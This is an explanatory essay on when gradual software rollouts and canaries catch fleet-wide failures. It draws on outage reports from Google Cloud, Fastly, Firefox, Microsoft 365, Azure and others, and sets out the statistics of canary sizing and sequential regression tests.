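Companies that rent computing from Google Cloud send it requests through APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate with each other. A Google program called Service Control checks whether the sender of each request has permission and is within its quota, the limit on its use. Each region of Google's cloud has its own copy of Service Control and its own database of the policies it applies.

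Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a Google customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control that made additional quota checks. The new version went out region by region without trouble. The code that later failed would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and Google made no such change during the rollout. Without one, even a month of running the new version in the first regions and comparing them with a control group would not have revealed the defect, because neither group would have run the faulty code.

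The defective code did not handle missing data. A program often finds data by following a pointer, which holds the data's address in memory. If the program tries to follow an empty pointer, it crashes.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, two weeks after the release, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases. Quotas apply to a customer's use of Google Cloud worldwide, so Google copies the policies between regions almost instantly. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025* (2025) explains that Spanner, the database that holds them, is built to replicate data across data centres in real time. Within seconds, every region had the blank fields. Service Control read them, reached the unused lines of code and crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

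The regions had separate programs and databases, but this gave little protection because the databases had the same contents. The outage therefore has features of both kinds of fleet-wide failure. The defective code had been in place for two weeks, like the latent out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's sensor, but the regions failed together because one policy reached them all at once. A slower release of the code would have helped only if it had still been under way on 12 June. If Google had copied the policy to one region first, only that region would have crashed. Google has since promised to propagate such data incrementally, with enough time to detect problems, even where the business wants it everywhere immediately.

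Google also blames the lack of a feature flag. It normally uses flags to turn a feature on gradually, starting with internal projects, and believes that a flag would have exposed this problem in staging. But the flag would have exposed it only if a policy with blank fields had appeared while the feature was partly on. Otherwise, the feature would have been on everywhere by 12 June and the same crash would have followed. Engineers might have tested a new policy as they turned the feature on, but the blank fields were unintended, and a test policy with every field filled in could have passed.

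The feature did have a "red button", a switch that turned off the part of Service Control that read these policies. Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and in effect everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first.

In some larger regions, the restarts also overloaded a database table, because many copies of Service Control started and read it at about the same time. Programs can avoid such a surge with randomized exponential backoff. Each copy waits for a random time before it tries again, and the range of possible waits grows after every failure. If 6,000 copies each read a table at a random moment within a minute, the table has to answer about 100 requests per second, rather than 6,000 in a single second.

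Service Control did not have backoff, so the engineers limited how fast copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Recovery in us-central-1 took up to about two hours and 40 minutes. The missing backoff was also a latent defect. A staged rollout is unlikely to reveal it, because machines that receive an update in small groups also restart in small groups.

### A rare valid input: Fastly, 8 June 2021

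Fastly, like Cloudflare, runs a worldwide network of servers that deliver other companies' websites. According to the company's account, Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*, Fastly began to deploy software on 12 May 2021 that contained a bug only a specific customer configuration could trigger under specific circumstances. On 8 June, 27 days later, a customer changed its settings in a way that met those conditions, and 85% of Fastly's network returned errors.

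The customer's setting was valid, so there was no reason for Fastly's software to reject it, whereas Google's could have rejected a policy with blank fields. Testing every combination of valid settings is rarely possible. A product with 30 independent on/off options has 2³⁰, or more than a billion, combinations. A staged rollout tests only the combinations that customers in the early rings use at the time, so it can easily miss one that a customer first chooses four weeks later. Rockwell nevertheless accepts that Fastly should have anticipated the problem.

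Fastly's monitoring detected the disruption within a minute, at 09:48 UTC. Engineers found the responsible setting at 10:27 and then disabled it, and services began to recover at 10:36. Rockwell writes that 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes, which would also be 10:36, but his timeline has the majority of services recovering only by 11:00. Fastly began deploying a permanent fix for the bug at 17:25.

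### An outside service: Firefox, 13 January 2022

In January 2022, Mozilla's Firefox browser became unusable for people around the world, although Mozilla had not released an update or changed a setting that could explain it. A change by Google, which hosted some of the servers that Firefox contacts in the background, triggered the failure.

Mozilla's *Retrospective and Technical Details on the recent Firefox Outage* (2022) explains that these servers sat behind load balancers, which spread connections over several machines. Mozilla had left the load balancers on "Automatic" for HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate. At 07:28 UTC on 13 January, Google made HTTP/3 the default without announcing it. Firefox uses HTTP/3 wherever a server supports it, so browsers began using it for some of these background connections.

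One of the services behind the load balancers collected telemetry, which is data about how the browser performs. When Firefox sends such data, it first states the length in a line called `Content-Length`. The failure then developed as follows:

1. Firefox's telemetry component wrote the line and passed the request to an intermediate library called viaduct, which changed the line's name to lower case.
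2. Firefox's main networking code checked whether the line was there. This check ignored the difference between capitals and small letters, so it found the line and did not add another.
3. The code for HTTP/3 looked for the line again, but this time the capitals mattered, and it found nothing.
4. It concluded that the request had no content and was complete. However, the code could stop only when no content remained to be sent, and the telemetry data was still waiting, so it repeated the same steps forever.

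All of Firefox's network traffic passes through a single thread, a sequence of instructions that runs one step at a time. The endless loop blocked that thread, so the browser could no longer load web pages. People who had turned telemetry off could browse normally.

Firefox had supported HTTP/3 since version 88, and some popular websites already used it. That experience was misleading because ordinary web pages do not go through viaduct. Mozilla's automatic tests also covered HTTP/3 for web content but not in combination with viaduct. A staged release of Firefox could not have tested the combination either while the telemetry servers still used the older protocol.

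Firefox works normally when its telemetry server is unreachable. The browsers froze because the server was reachable but had begun to use another protocol. Mozilla had foreseen this kind of risk for a few critical services, such as the one that delivers updates, and avoided experimental technology for their connections.

Mozilla's engineers first looked for a change of their own and found none. They then saw in logs that the telemetry servers had begun to use HTTP/3, and turned it off on those servers at 09:12, an hour and 44 minutes after Google's change. This unblocked users before the engineers knew what the bug was. The fix required no update on users' computers, which would have been difficult to install with a frozen browser. Mozilla also began to review its other services for settings that let a hosting company make such a choice for it.

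### Load: Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Users of Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting and chat program Teams, connect to many of its services through gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft began rolling out a fix specific to these gateways. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who publicly explained the outage, as saying that the update went through "safe deployment" and reached the whole world over several weeks without any observed problems. It then ran everywhere for more than three months.

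In its final report, dated 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect in a Windows configuration that the Exchange Online gateways used but ordinary Windows computers did not. Under increased load, the defect caused what Lamanna called lock contention, which made servers unresponsive.

A lock prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. While one part holds the lock, any other part that needs it has to wait. Contention occurs when many parts need the lock at the same time. A processor with more cores can work on more requests at once, so more of them may be waiting for the same lock.

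Suppose each request needs 100 microseconds of work that any core can do and another 10 microseconds holding the lock. (These are invented numbers, not Microsoft's.) The lock can serve at most 100,000 requests per second, however many cores the machine has. A machine with four cores can process only about 36,000 requests per second, so the lock is free most of the time. A machine with 64 cores could process about 580,000 requests per second without the limit, but the lock holds it to 100,000. At that rate, 11 cores are enough, and the other 53 wait.

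Waiting requests also occupy memory, and a core may use up its time repeatedly checking whether the lock is free. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the newer gateway servers ran out of processor capacity and memory and stopped responding.

Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer cores. In the example above, a four-core test machine would reach its own limit long before the lock became a problem. The rollout to live gateways included the larger machines, but for three months they did not receive the load that triggered the defect.

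The final report names three conditions that together exposed the defect:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity, by about 14% according to El Cronista.
- Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange Online gateways. Microsoft has two gateway systems of different design so that services can switch between them, and Teams had switched at 01:07 UTC on 12 November.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

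Microsoft's earlier explanations differed. It first blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and "a recent network change", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). On 16 November, Lamanna attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day. The final report is more reliable because Microsoft had more time to investigate, though Lamanna had also said that routine maintenance would return the missing servers to use.

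All three conditions were within normal operating limits, and Microsoft considers even the combination normal for gateways without the defect. Using the invented numbers, suppose each large server normally receives 80,000 requests per second at the daily peak. With 14% of the servers out of use, the others each receive 80,000 ÷ 0.86, or about 93,000. If Teams adds 10% to the traffic, the load rises to about 102,000, which exceeds the lock's limit and adds about 2,000 requests to the queue every second. Without the maintenance, the Teams traffic would have raised the load to only 88,000.

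The daily peak also explains why the outage began about 15 hours after the Teams switch, at 16:20 UTC, which was late morning on the US East Coast. An engineer who checked the gateways an hour or two after the switch would probably have found nothing wrong.

### How the failure spread from server to server

When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends users to one that still works. This normally keeps the service available, but on 12 November it spread the failure. If a share *f* of the servers is down and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server receives 1/(1 − *f*) times its usual load, which is twice as much when half the servers are down and five times as much when 80% are. Each server that stopped therefore worsened the lock contention on the others, which all had the same defect.

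Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that the defect appeared across the fleet in less than two hours and that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. Some news reports combined the two statements, but he did not say that the worst point came within those two hours. El Cronista's summary of the final report applies the 80% figure only to servers in North America.

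Microsoft had designed the gateways to keep a failure within one region. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026) reports that the company divides them by region into thousands of units of capacity. A separate fault had disabled the barriers between these divisions, and it too went unnoticed until the gateways failed.

IBTimes Australia reports that Exchange Online and the services that depend on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, with problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' practices and community health services. Some operations were cancelled, and some staff went back to paper records.

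### Why Microsoft could not simply roll back

Google, Fastly and Mozilla ended their outages before they had repaired the defective code, by removing the trigger or switching off the feature that reacted to it. Microsoft moved Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office programs to the other gateway system, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. It could not move Exchange Online.

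Restarting the Exchange Online gateways did not remove the load either. Connections had built up while the servers were down, and the first servers to return received so many at once that they stopped responding again. The company's automatic recovery was not designed for a failure this broad.

The remaining option was to remove the defect, but Lamanna said that the usual methods, including rollback and feature flags, could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. A rollback is quick when the latest change is the faulty one, because engineers know what to suspect and still have the previous version ready. In November, the previous version presumably also contained the July fix. Returning to the software of early July would have removed every later improvement to the gateways and introduced its own risks.

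A flag would have helped only if Microsoft's engineers had built one around the July fix and kept it until November. Programmers often delete a flag once its feature is on for everyone, because old flags make code harder to maintain. Microsoft's engineers would also have needed to know which flag to turn off, and a server that has stopped responding may not receive the instruction. Google could use its red button two weeks after the release because the switch already existed and engineers found the cause in ten minutes. Microsoft's engineers took until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a surge in traffic.

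The engineers eventually wrote an update that reverted only the affected connection-handling code. They took each server out of service, restarted it because it was unresponsive, installed the update, restarted it again to activate the change, and put it back into use. They worked through the servers in groups. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, they had reversed the July change on part of the gateways' capacity.

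The main disruption ended at 16:10 that day, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November. In the meantime, it had set Exchange Online to keep trying to deliver each message for 48 hours instead of 24. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the delayed messages stayed in queues and arrived once the service recovered.

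## Which fleet-wide failures does gradual rollout catch?

Gradual rollout catches a failure if it controls the arrival of the defect or the trigger, whichever comes later, and if the harm shows on the first machines to fail in time to stop the rollout. A failure needs both a defect and a trigger, which often reach a machine by different routes, months apart. The machine fails at max(D, T), the later of the defect's arrival time D and the trigger's arrival time T.

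In the supermarket example, D differed from shop to shop, but T was the same hour in October everywhere and came after every D, so all the tills failed together. The order was reversed with Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rule, because the ordinary web traffic that triggered the excessive backtracking was already there before the rule arrived. Each server's problems therefore began at D, which was almost the same second worldwide. If Cloudflare had delivered the rule to one city at a time, D would have differed from city to city.

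### Five conditions

Spreading failures over time helps only if somebody notices the first ones and stops the release. A staged rollout catches a failure when all of these conditions hold:

1. The trigger occurs during the bake time.
2. The trigger reaches the canary.
3. The canary resembles the rest of the fleet in whatever makes the defect harmful.
4. The harm shows in something the operator measures.
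5. The operator can stop the rollout before the harm spreads.

In Google's 2025 outage, the trigger came too late for a gradual rollout to catch the fault, after the software had looked healthy for two weeks. Some upgrades also do damage that stays hidden for a while. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes one in HDFS, a system that spreads files over many machines. The new version read a saved record of the file system in an older format but left one internal index empty, and later saved a new record without that index. The files became inaccessible when the system next tried to load the new record, so an engineer who stopped watching before then would have seen nothing wrong.

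A trigger can also occur during the bake time without affecting the canary. Suppose the supermarket chain had still been trying out its program in ten shops on the last Sunday of October. If all ten closed in the evening, their tills would have recorded no sales in the repeated hour.

A canary may encounter the trigger for a failure but lack another condition that the trigger needs to cause harm. Microsoft's load tests of the Microsoft 365 gateways had this problem because they concentrated on weaker machines, according to iTnews. A canary made up of such machines would have had the same problem.

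Machines can differ in their data as well as their hardware. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fault that appeared after an upgrade of the Cassandra database from version 2.2 to 3.0. A request for one row of a table returned two rows, but only if the table's last column had been deleted and the row ended exactly at the boundary of a storage block. A canary whose tables met only one of these conditions would have passed.

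That fault produces a wrong answer instead of a crash, so a monitor that counts errors would miss it. Cloudflare's older traffic program had a similar problem in November 2025, when it gave every visitor a bot score of zero and kept running. The company would have had to monitor the scores to notice.

Gradual rollout can also fail when the change spreads faster than problems are detected, or when the canary harms machines that don't have the change. Cloudflare's first alert in 2019 took three minutes, so with one-minute steps, the rule would have reached several more groups before anyone knew. In another Cassandra upgrade that Zhang and colleagues examined, machines with the new version sent messages that the old version could not read. The machines still running the old version got stuck trying to process them, and the whole cluster (the group of machines that jointly ran the database) stopped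 working. The first errors appeared on the machines without the change, so an engineer comparing the two groups might have thought the canary was healthier.

### Staging the trigger

The CrowdStrike and Google outages each combined an old defect, released in stages, with a trigger pushed everywhere at once. In both cases the machines failed soon after the trigger arrived, so staging it would probably have limited the damage to a few crashed computers or one crashed region. These outages therefore do not fit a simple division between push-synchronized failures, which staged rollout catches, and latent-defect failures, which it misses.

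CrowdStrike addressed the defect and the trigger separately. It planned to make the corrected sensor generally available by 9 August 2024, and it changed the Content Validator to accept only a wildcard in field 21. The validator change removed the trigger, which protected machines that still had the defective sensor.

Microsoft already staged triggers, and in October 2025 its system worked once and failed once. Azure Front Door carries internet traffic to customers' applications through more than 200 sites. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes three channels for changes. New program versions take two to three weeks to reach every site. Shared security data, such as descriptions of known attacks, goes out daily with a bake time of over 12 hours. Customers' settings took only 5 to 10 minutes, though they still passed through a canary and several larger stages with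 health checks. Both October outages came through this channel.

On 7 October, a customer's change led the system to produce a faulty piece of configuration data, which could trigger a latent defect on the servers. The staged system blocked the data. Two days later, engineers manually cleaning up the stuck data bypassed the protection. The data then reached the next stage and triggered the defect at some sites, mainly in Europe and Africa. This is the closest case here to a controlled comparison, because it involved the same data and the same defect, once with the protection in force and once without it.

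The failure of 29 October began with another faulty piece of configuration data, and this time nobody bypassed anything. Each server has a master process, which loads new configuration and passes it to the worker processes that handle traffic. The events on a server went in this order:

1. The master loaded the new configuration and the workers began to use it.
2. The server reported success, which allowed the rollout to continue.
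3. The master later cleared the old configuration from memory. A bug in how it counted what was still in use made it crash.

The report of success came before the cleanup, so every stage passed its health checks and the data spread worldwide. The system also saved the data as the "last known good" configuration, the copy meant for automatic rollback. When the masters crashed, they brought down the workers, and reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about four and a half hours.

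Tiwari and colleagues report that a server now finishes all this processing before it signals success, so Microsoft can detect such a fault within 10 seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the bake times. As a result, a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach every site in December 2025, though Microsoft wanted to return to nearly the old speed.

### Loads, dates and other people's changes

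Gradual rollout can't catch a failure triggered by a date, because a vendor can't make the date arrive in one region first. Microsoft's Azure cloud failed on 29 February 2012 because of a defect in how it handled the leap day. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers then deployed an upgrade to fix the problem, but it was incompatible with a network component and caused another three-hour outage. Staging the upgrade could have caught this second fault.

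Customer demand is equally hard to introduce in stages. The Microsoft 365 outage required both peak North American traffic and the presence of Teams on the Exchange Online gateways. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that Teams had moved there automatically after a routing problem in the eastern United States, so nobody chose the timing. The missing 14% of gateway capacity was out of service while Microsoft deployed a new version of its software. Even a careful rollout takes machines out of service and adds load to the others, which here helped trigger a defect from a previous rollout.

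A vendor can stage the load it creates itself. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure that began on 30 September 2026 and affected networking services in 33 regions. An earlier change had slowed the service from which Azure's network gateways fetch their configuration. Microsoft had also paused operating system updates for some gateways. When the pause expired, many gateways updated and restarted within a short time, and their requests overwhelmed the slowed service. Microsoft now plans to resume paused updates in stages.

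As a safeguard, the updates changed one gateway of a redundant pair and checked its health before starting on the other. However, the check passed the first gateway as healthy before it had recovered its configuration. The update then moved to the second gateway, and some customers lost their connection because neither was ready.

Other triggers come from outside the company but still pass through its systems. Azure Front Door stages its customers' settings, so Fastly could in principle have tried the customer setting that triggered its June 2021 outage at a few sites first. Mozilla had let Google choose which protocol its servers used. If Mozilla had made that choice itself, it could have turned on HTTP/3 on one server first and watched for frozen browsers.

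### The cases compared

The entries in the last column are inferences about what would have happened, except for the one marked as observed. "Not reported" means the company's account does not give the date or the method.

| Failure | Arrival of the defect | Arrival of the trigger | Would staging have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Firewall rule, 2 July; all at once | Ordinary traffic, already present | Yes, by staging the rule |
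| Fastly, June 2021 | Software from 12 May; stages not reported | Customer's setting, 8 June; stages not reported | Perhaps, by staging the setting |
| Firefox, January 2022 | Earlier browser version; stages not reported | Google's new default, 13 January; outside Mozilla's control | Only if Mozilla had controlled the switch |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Sensor 7.11, 28 February; in stages | New content, 19 July; all at once | Yes, by staging the content |
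| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New code from 29 May; in stages | Policy data, 12 June; all at once | Yes, by staging the policy data |
| Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Server software, date not reported; normally in stages | Configuration data of 7 October; in stages until the bypass | Yes (observed before the bypass) |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Server software, date not reported; normally in stages | Configuration data, then the delayed cleanup; data in stages | Only with checks after the cleanup |
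| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Size limit in server software, date not reported | Oversized file, 18 November; all at once | Yes, by staging the file |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Faulty deletion request, date not reported | Deletion task, 20 February; gradual but without health checks | Probably, by staging the address data |
| Azure gateways, September 2026 | Change that slowed a service, date not reported | Resumed updates, 30 September; many at once | Probably, by staging the resumption |
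| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Gateway fix, from July; in stages | Combined load, 12 November; impossible to stage | No |

In most of these cases, the defect was already installed when the trigger came. Cloudflare's 2019 rule is the clearest exception. This may be partly because companies that stage their code releases stop many bad versions early, so the remaining outages come through other channels.

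The table cannot prove this or give a success rate for staged rollout, because it contains only failures that became outages. When a canary stops a bad release, a few users see errors for some minutes, and the company has little reason to publish an account.

### How often does a change cause the failure?

Estimates of how many failures come from changes vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Google attributes most of its incidents to new programs and configurations. Zhang and colleagues cite two other studies. Gunawi and others surveyed 597 public reports on cloud outages and found that 16% involved a hardware or software upgrade. Liu and others studied 112 severe incidents in a Microsoft Azure cluster and found that incompatible assumptions about data formats caused 21% of them. Only some of those incompatibilities came from upgrades.

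Upgrades seem to cause a small share of all failures but a larger share of the worst ones. Only 7 of 198 randomly chosen failures in distributed systems (systems that run across many machines) were upgrade failures. Microsoft's Azure blog published post-mortems of only the most severe outages, and three of the five involved upgrade failures. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018) calls failures during upgrades the largest single cause of catastrophic cloud failures. That could be true even if upgrades cause only 16% of outages, provided the other outages have many different causes.

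Zhang and colleagues collected 123 upgrade failures from the public bug reports of eight widely used open-source systems, with two-thirds coming from Cassandra and HDFS. They counted a failure only if the upgrade itself caused it, for example because the old and new versions could not correctly read each other's data. They excluded faults that would also appear on a fresh installation of the new version, and failures caused by a configuration change alone. The study therefore leaves out many of the faults a canary is meant to find.

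Of these 123 failures, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of every kind. For 112 of them, the researchers could compare the dates of the bug report and the release. Developers had caught 42 before release, and the other 70 (63%) were found afterwards. In Cassandra, close to 80% were found after release, even though its developers had written some upgrade tests.

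The 63% measures escapes from the developers' own testing before release, not escapes from canaries. A company that downloads a new version of Cassandra may still try it on a few machines before upgrading the rest, and some of the 70 reports could have come from such a trial.

Other figures in the study suggest that a small canary upgrade with realistic data would expose many of the failures. Close to 90% of them occurred every time the triggering conditions were met, regardless of exact timing. About 70% had obvious symptoms such as a crash, so at least about 60% had both properties. None needed more than three machines, and half occurred under the standard test workload with default settings.

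However, such a trial should use a separate cluster, because a canary inside the main cluster could cause the outage it is meant to prevent. In 34 of the 123 cases, the failure brought down the whole cluster. In another 16 or 18 (the study gives both numbers), service degraded badly while old and new versions ran side by side, as they do during a machine-by-machine rollout.

Five years later, Han and colleagues still found many of these faults with UpFuzz, a tool that runs random sequences of database commands on the old version, upgrades the system and checks for failures. In the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase, it found 15 previously unknown faults in which the new version mishandled the old version's data. Six could crash the cluster, and four could lose or corrupt data. Developers had confirmed eight of the 15 when the paper appeared.

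Zhang and colleagues estimated that developers could trigger more than 70% of the upgrade failures with test workloads they already had, but Han and colleagues report that the testing tool built on this idea triggered only a third. The higher figure depends on having the right combination of tests and versions, so the lower one is probably a better guide to what developers can expect in practice.

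In both the CrowdStrike and Google outages, a program received data it could not handle after the program's rollout had finished. Han and colleagues also describe these outages as data-format inconsistencies, which fits, but placing them during an upgrade is misleading. Testing the move from one version to the next would not necessarily have included the missing 21st value or the blank policy fields.

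### Would a longer bake have found the defect?

Every latent defect was introduced by a change, so a longer wait between rollout stages would sometimes have exposed it. At Azure Front Door on 29 October 2025, the crash followed the rollout soon enough that a somewhat longer wait at the canary stage would probably have revealed the defect. At Google, a little over two weeks in the first region would have been enough.

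Nobody at Google knew on 29 May that a bake would need to last two weeks, however, and other triggers take much longer to appear. Microsoft's July change ran worldwide for more than three months without a problem, and a bake would have needed about four months to expose the fault. A company that released a new version every week and baked each one for that long would have about 17 versions waiting at once. A version released in March 2024 with a leap-day bug would have to stay in its first ring until 29 February 2028 for the bake to expose it.

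Those delays would also hold back fixes, such as Microsoft's July change. A half-finished rollout would not have guaranteed a smaller outage either. If half the gateways had still been running the previous version on 12 November and the other half had failed, the remaining gateways would have had to carry all the traffic.

Operators can often catch more failures by causing the trigger during the bake. Microsoft did this at Azure Front Door when it moved the cleanup ahead of the success signal. Tiwari and colleagues also planned to have automated tests of invalid and unexpected combinations of settings by February 2026, so that engineers would not have to wait for a customer to produce them. Similarly, a supermarket chain can set the clock on one test till to the last Sunday of October and ring up a sale.

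## How large must a canary be, and how long must it run?

Adding machines to the canary helps an operator find a fault sooner if the fault strikes machines one at a time. If it strikes every machine at the same moment, the operator can only wait. The formulas below for these two cases use illustrative fault rates, not measured ones.

### Faults that strike one machine at a time

Suppose a new version crashes each machine at random, on average *p* times per hour of running, and one machine's crash has no effect on the others. A canary of *n* machines that runs for *t* hours provides *nt* machine-hours. If *p* is small, a single machine-hour passes without a crash with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), which is very close to e^(−*pnt*). The chance of seeing at least one crash is therefore

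1 − e^(−*pnt*).

This reaches 95% when *pnt* is about 3, so the canary needs about 3/*p* machine-hours.

If *p* is one in a million per machine-hour, 10,000 machines running for 24 hours have only a 21% chance of showing the fault. A 95% chance takes three million machine-hours, which is 300 hours on the same 10,000 machines or 24 hours on 125,000.

Missing such a fault is not a disaster, because it would cause only about one crash an hour in a fleet of a million machines. A fault that stops a whole fleet soon after a push has a far higher *p*. If an update crashes each machine after ten minutes on average, *p* is 6 and the canary needs only half a machine-hour. Ten machines provide that in three minutes.

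The formula treats ten machines running for one hour as equal to one machine running for ten hours. That is wrong for a memory leak, in which a program keeps using more memory without releasing it. If the leak takes five hours to fill a machine's memory, then even among 10,000 machines, none will crash from it in the first hour.

### Triggers that strike every machine together

Now suppose that the new version is harmless until some shared event occurs, such as an unusual load or a bad record that reaches every region. The event arrives at random, on average λ times a day. The chance of meeting it during a bake of *T* days is

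1 − e^(−λ*T*).

The number of machines does not appear in this formula because the failure depends on the same event whether the canary has ten machines or 10,000. If the event happens once every 100 days on average, a one-day bake has a 1% chance of catching it, and a bake needs to run for about 300 days to have a 95% chance.

| Bake time | Independent fault, 10,000 machines | Independent fault, 100,000 machines | Shared trigger, canary of any size |
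|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 1 day | 21% | 91% | 1% |
| 7 days | 81% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 30 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 300 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

This is why a canary that works well against push-synchronized failures can do little against latent-defect failures. Ordinary traffic triggered the failure in Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rule, and ordinary Windows activity triggered the one in CrowdStrike's content, so a few machines would have shown the harm within minutes. The defects at Google Cloud and Microsoft 365 needed a trigger that had not yet occurred anywhere.

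An operator doesn't know the trigger rate λ in advance. After a week without a failure, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that occur more often than about once every 2.3 days on average.

### Telling a bad release from ordinary errors

These formulas count a single crash as a detection, but a real service always produces some errors. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) explain in *Canary Analysis Service* that Google's automated system checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. Meta also relies heavily on such comparisons. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* that a fixed limit may raise a false alarm when traffic peaks, whereas a control group gets busier along with the canary.

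Detecting a small regression, or change for the worse from one version to the next, takes a large sample. Suppose 1% of requests normally fail and a new version raises this to 1.1%. In 10,000 requests each, the control has about 100 failures and the canary about 110. But chance alone typically moves a count of 100 by about 10, its square root, so it could easily explain the extra failures. With a million requests each, the counts are about 10,000 and 11,000, and chance typically moves them by only about 100, so it is unlikely to explain the extra thousand failures. In general, detecting a regression half as large takes about four times as many requests.

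Averages can also hide a regression. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix monitors the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. The average delay can stay the same while the longest delays get longer, affecting viewers who may already be close to giving up on the service.

Their tests therefore compare the whole distribution, meaning the share of videos that start within one second, two seconds and every other possible limit. Measuring the difference between the groups to within *r* at every limit at once, with 95% confidence, takes 2 ln(4/0.05)/*r*² observations per group. That is about 880 per group for an accuracy of ten percentage points and about 88,000 for one point.

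### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

If the first 500 observations already look terrible, developers don't want to wait for all 88,000. Netflix's developers therefore checked their results repeatedly, using statistical tests that are valid only for a single look. At the usual 5% level, such a test raises a false alarm in about one in twenty comparisons between identical versions. Each further look increases the chance of a false alarm, and a single false alarm is enough to stop a good release.

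Lindon and colleagues measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms in 100 simulated canary tests with no difference between the groups. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Of the two standard methods, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms in 64 simulations and the Mann–Whitney test in 57. A sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, raised none.

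A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over all the looks stays within the chosen 5%. One simple method divides the 5% among the looks in proportion to 1/*n*², where *n* is the number of the look. The first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34% and so on. Because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never total more than 5%, however long the engineers keep looking. Netflix uses a rule by Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas that gives the same guarantee with narrower margins.

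The sequential rule gives less precision than a single look at the same amount of data. According to the formulas in the Netflix paper, 1,000 observations determine one group's distribution to within 4.3 percentage points for a single look, but only to within 8.7 points under the sequential rule. Matching the single-look precision takes about four times as many observations. However, the sequential rule lets engineers stop the release as soon as a large regression appears. They can also set a tolerance in advance and end the test once it has ruled out any larger difference.

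In one canary test at Netflix, this method detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented playback on multiple devices, and the drop in successful starts was clear after 11 seconds. Netflix's previous approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. Measuring delays alone could have missed the playback bug, because a video that never starts has no delay to record.

These times depend on heavy traffic, and measurements from a rarely used device take much longer to accumulate. A better test shortens the time between the first harm and the alarm, but it does not make a shared trigger occur sooner.

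### Harm that comes late

Memory leaks complicate the comparison between the old and new versions, because some devices crash within minutes and others after hours. A device that has not crashed yet may not have run for long enough. Lindon and Kallus (2026) developed a sequential test for this situation in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* and applied it to data from a real canary test. Each device in the canary test had an equal chance of getting either version when its app started.

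The method estimates how many devices would have crashed by now if all of them had the new version, and how many if all had the old one. Suppose each version went to about half the devices, and 30 with the new version and 10 with the old one have crashed. The estimates are then 60 and 20. The margins of error account for continuous monitoring, as in the earlier Netflix work. In the real test, the increase in crashes was detectable almost immediately.

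The estimate covers only what has happened so far. In a simulation by Lindon and Kallus, one version looked better at first because its good results came sooner, but the other finished with the higher total. A comparison that is correct for the first hour can therefore be a poor guide to the first month. Engineers using their method still have to decide how long to watch.

### Automated analysis at Google, Microsoft and Meta

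By 2018, Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new programs, configurations and data. A separate rollout tool installs the change on the canary and specifies which machines to compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It compares measurements such as the crash rate and the share of failed requests, and returns a pass or fail.

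One failed check fails the whole canary, so each added check makes a false alarm more likely. If a canary had to pass 14 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about half of all good releases would fail. Davidovič and Beyer recommend using a few measurements that change drastically when a system is unhealthy.

The service also records how each program usually behaves during a release and ignores differences that are normal for it. This reduces false alarms, but if an engineer keeps retrying a bad release, the service gradually comes to treat the fault as normal. Some engineers have also ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

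Google's own analysis suggests that the service has prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review, and that groups that don't use it have noticeably more such outages. That comparison is weak evidence, because groups that use the service may also be more careful in other ways.

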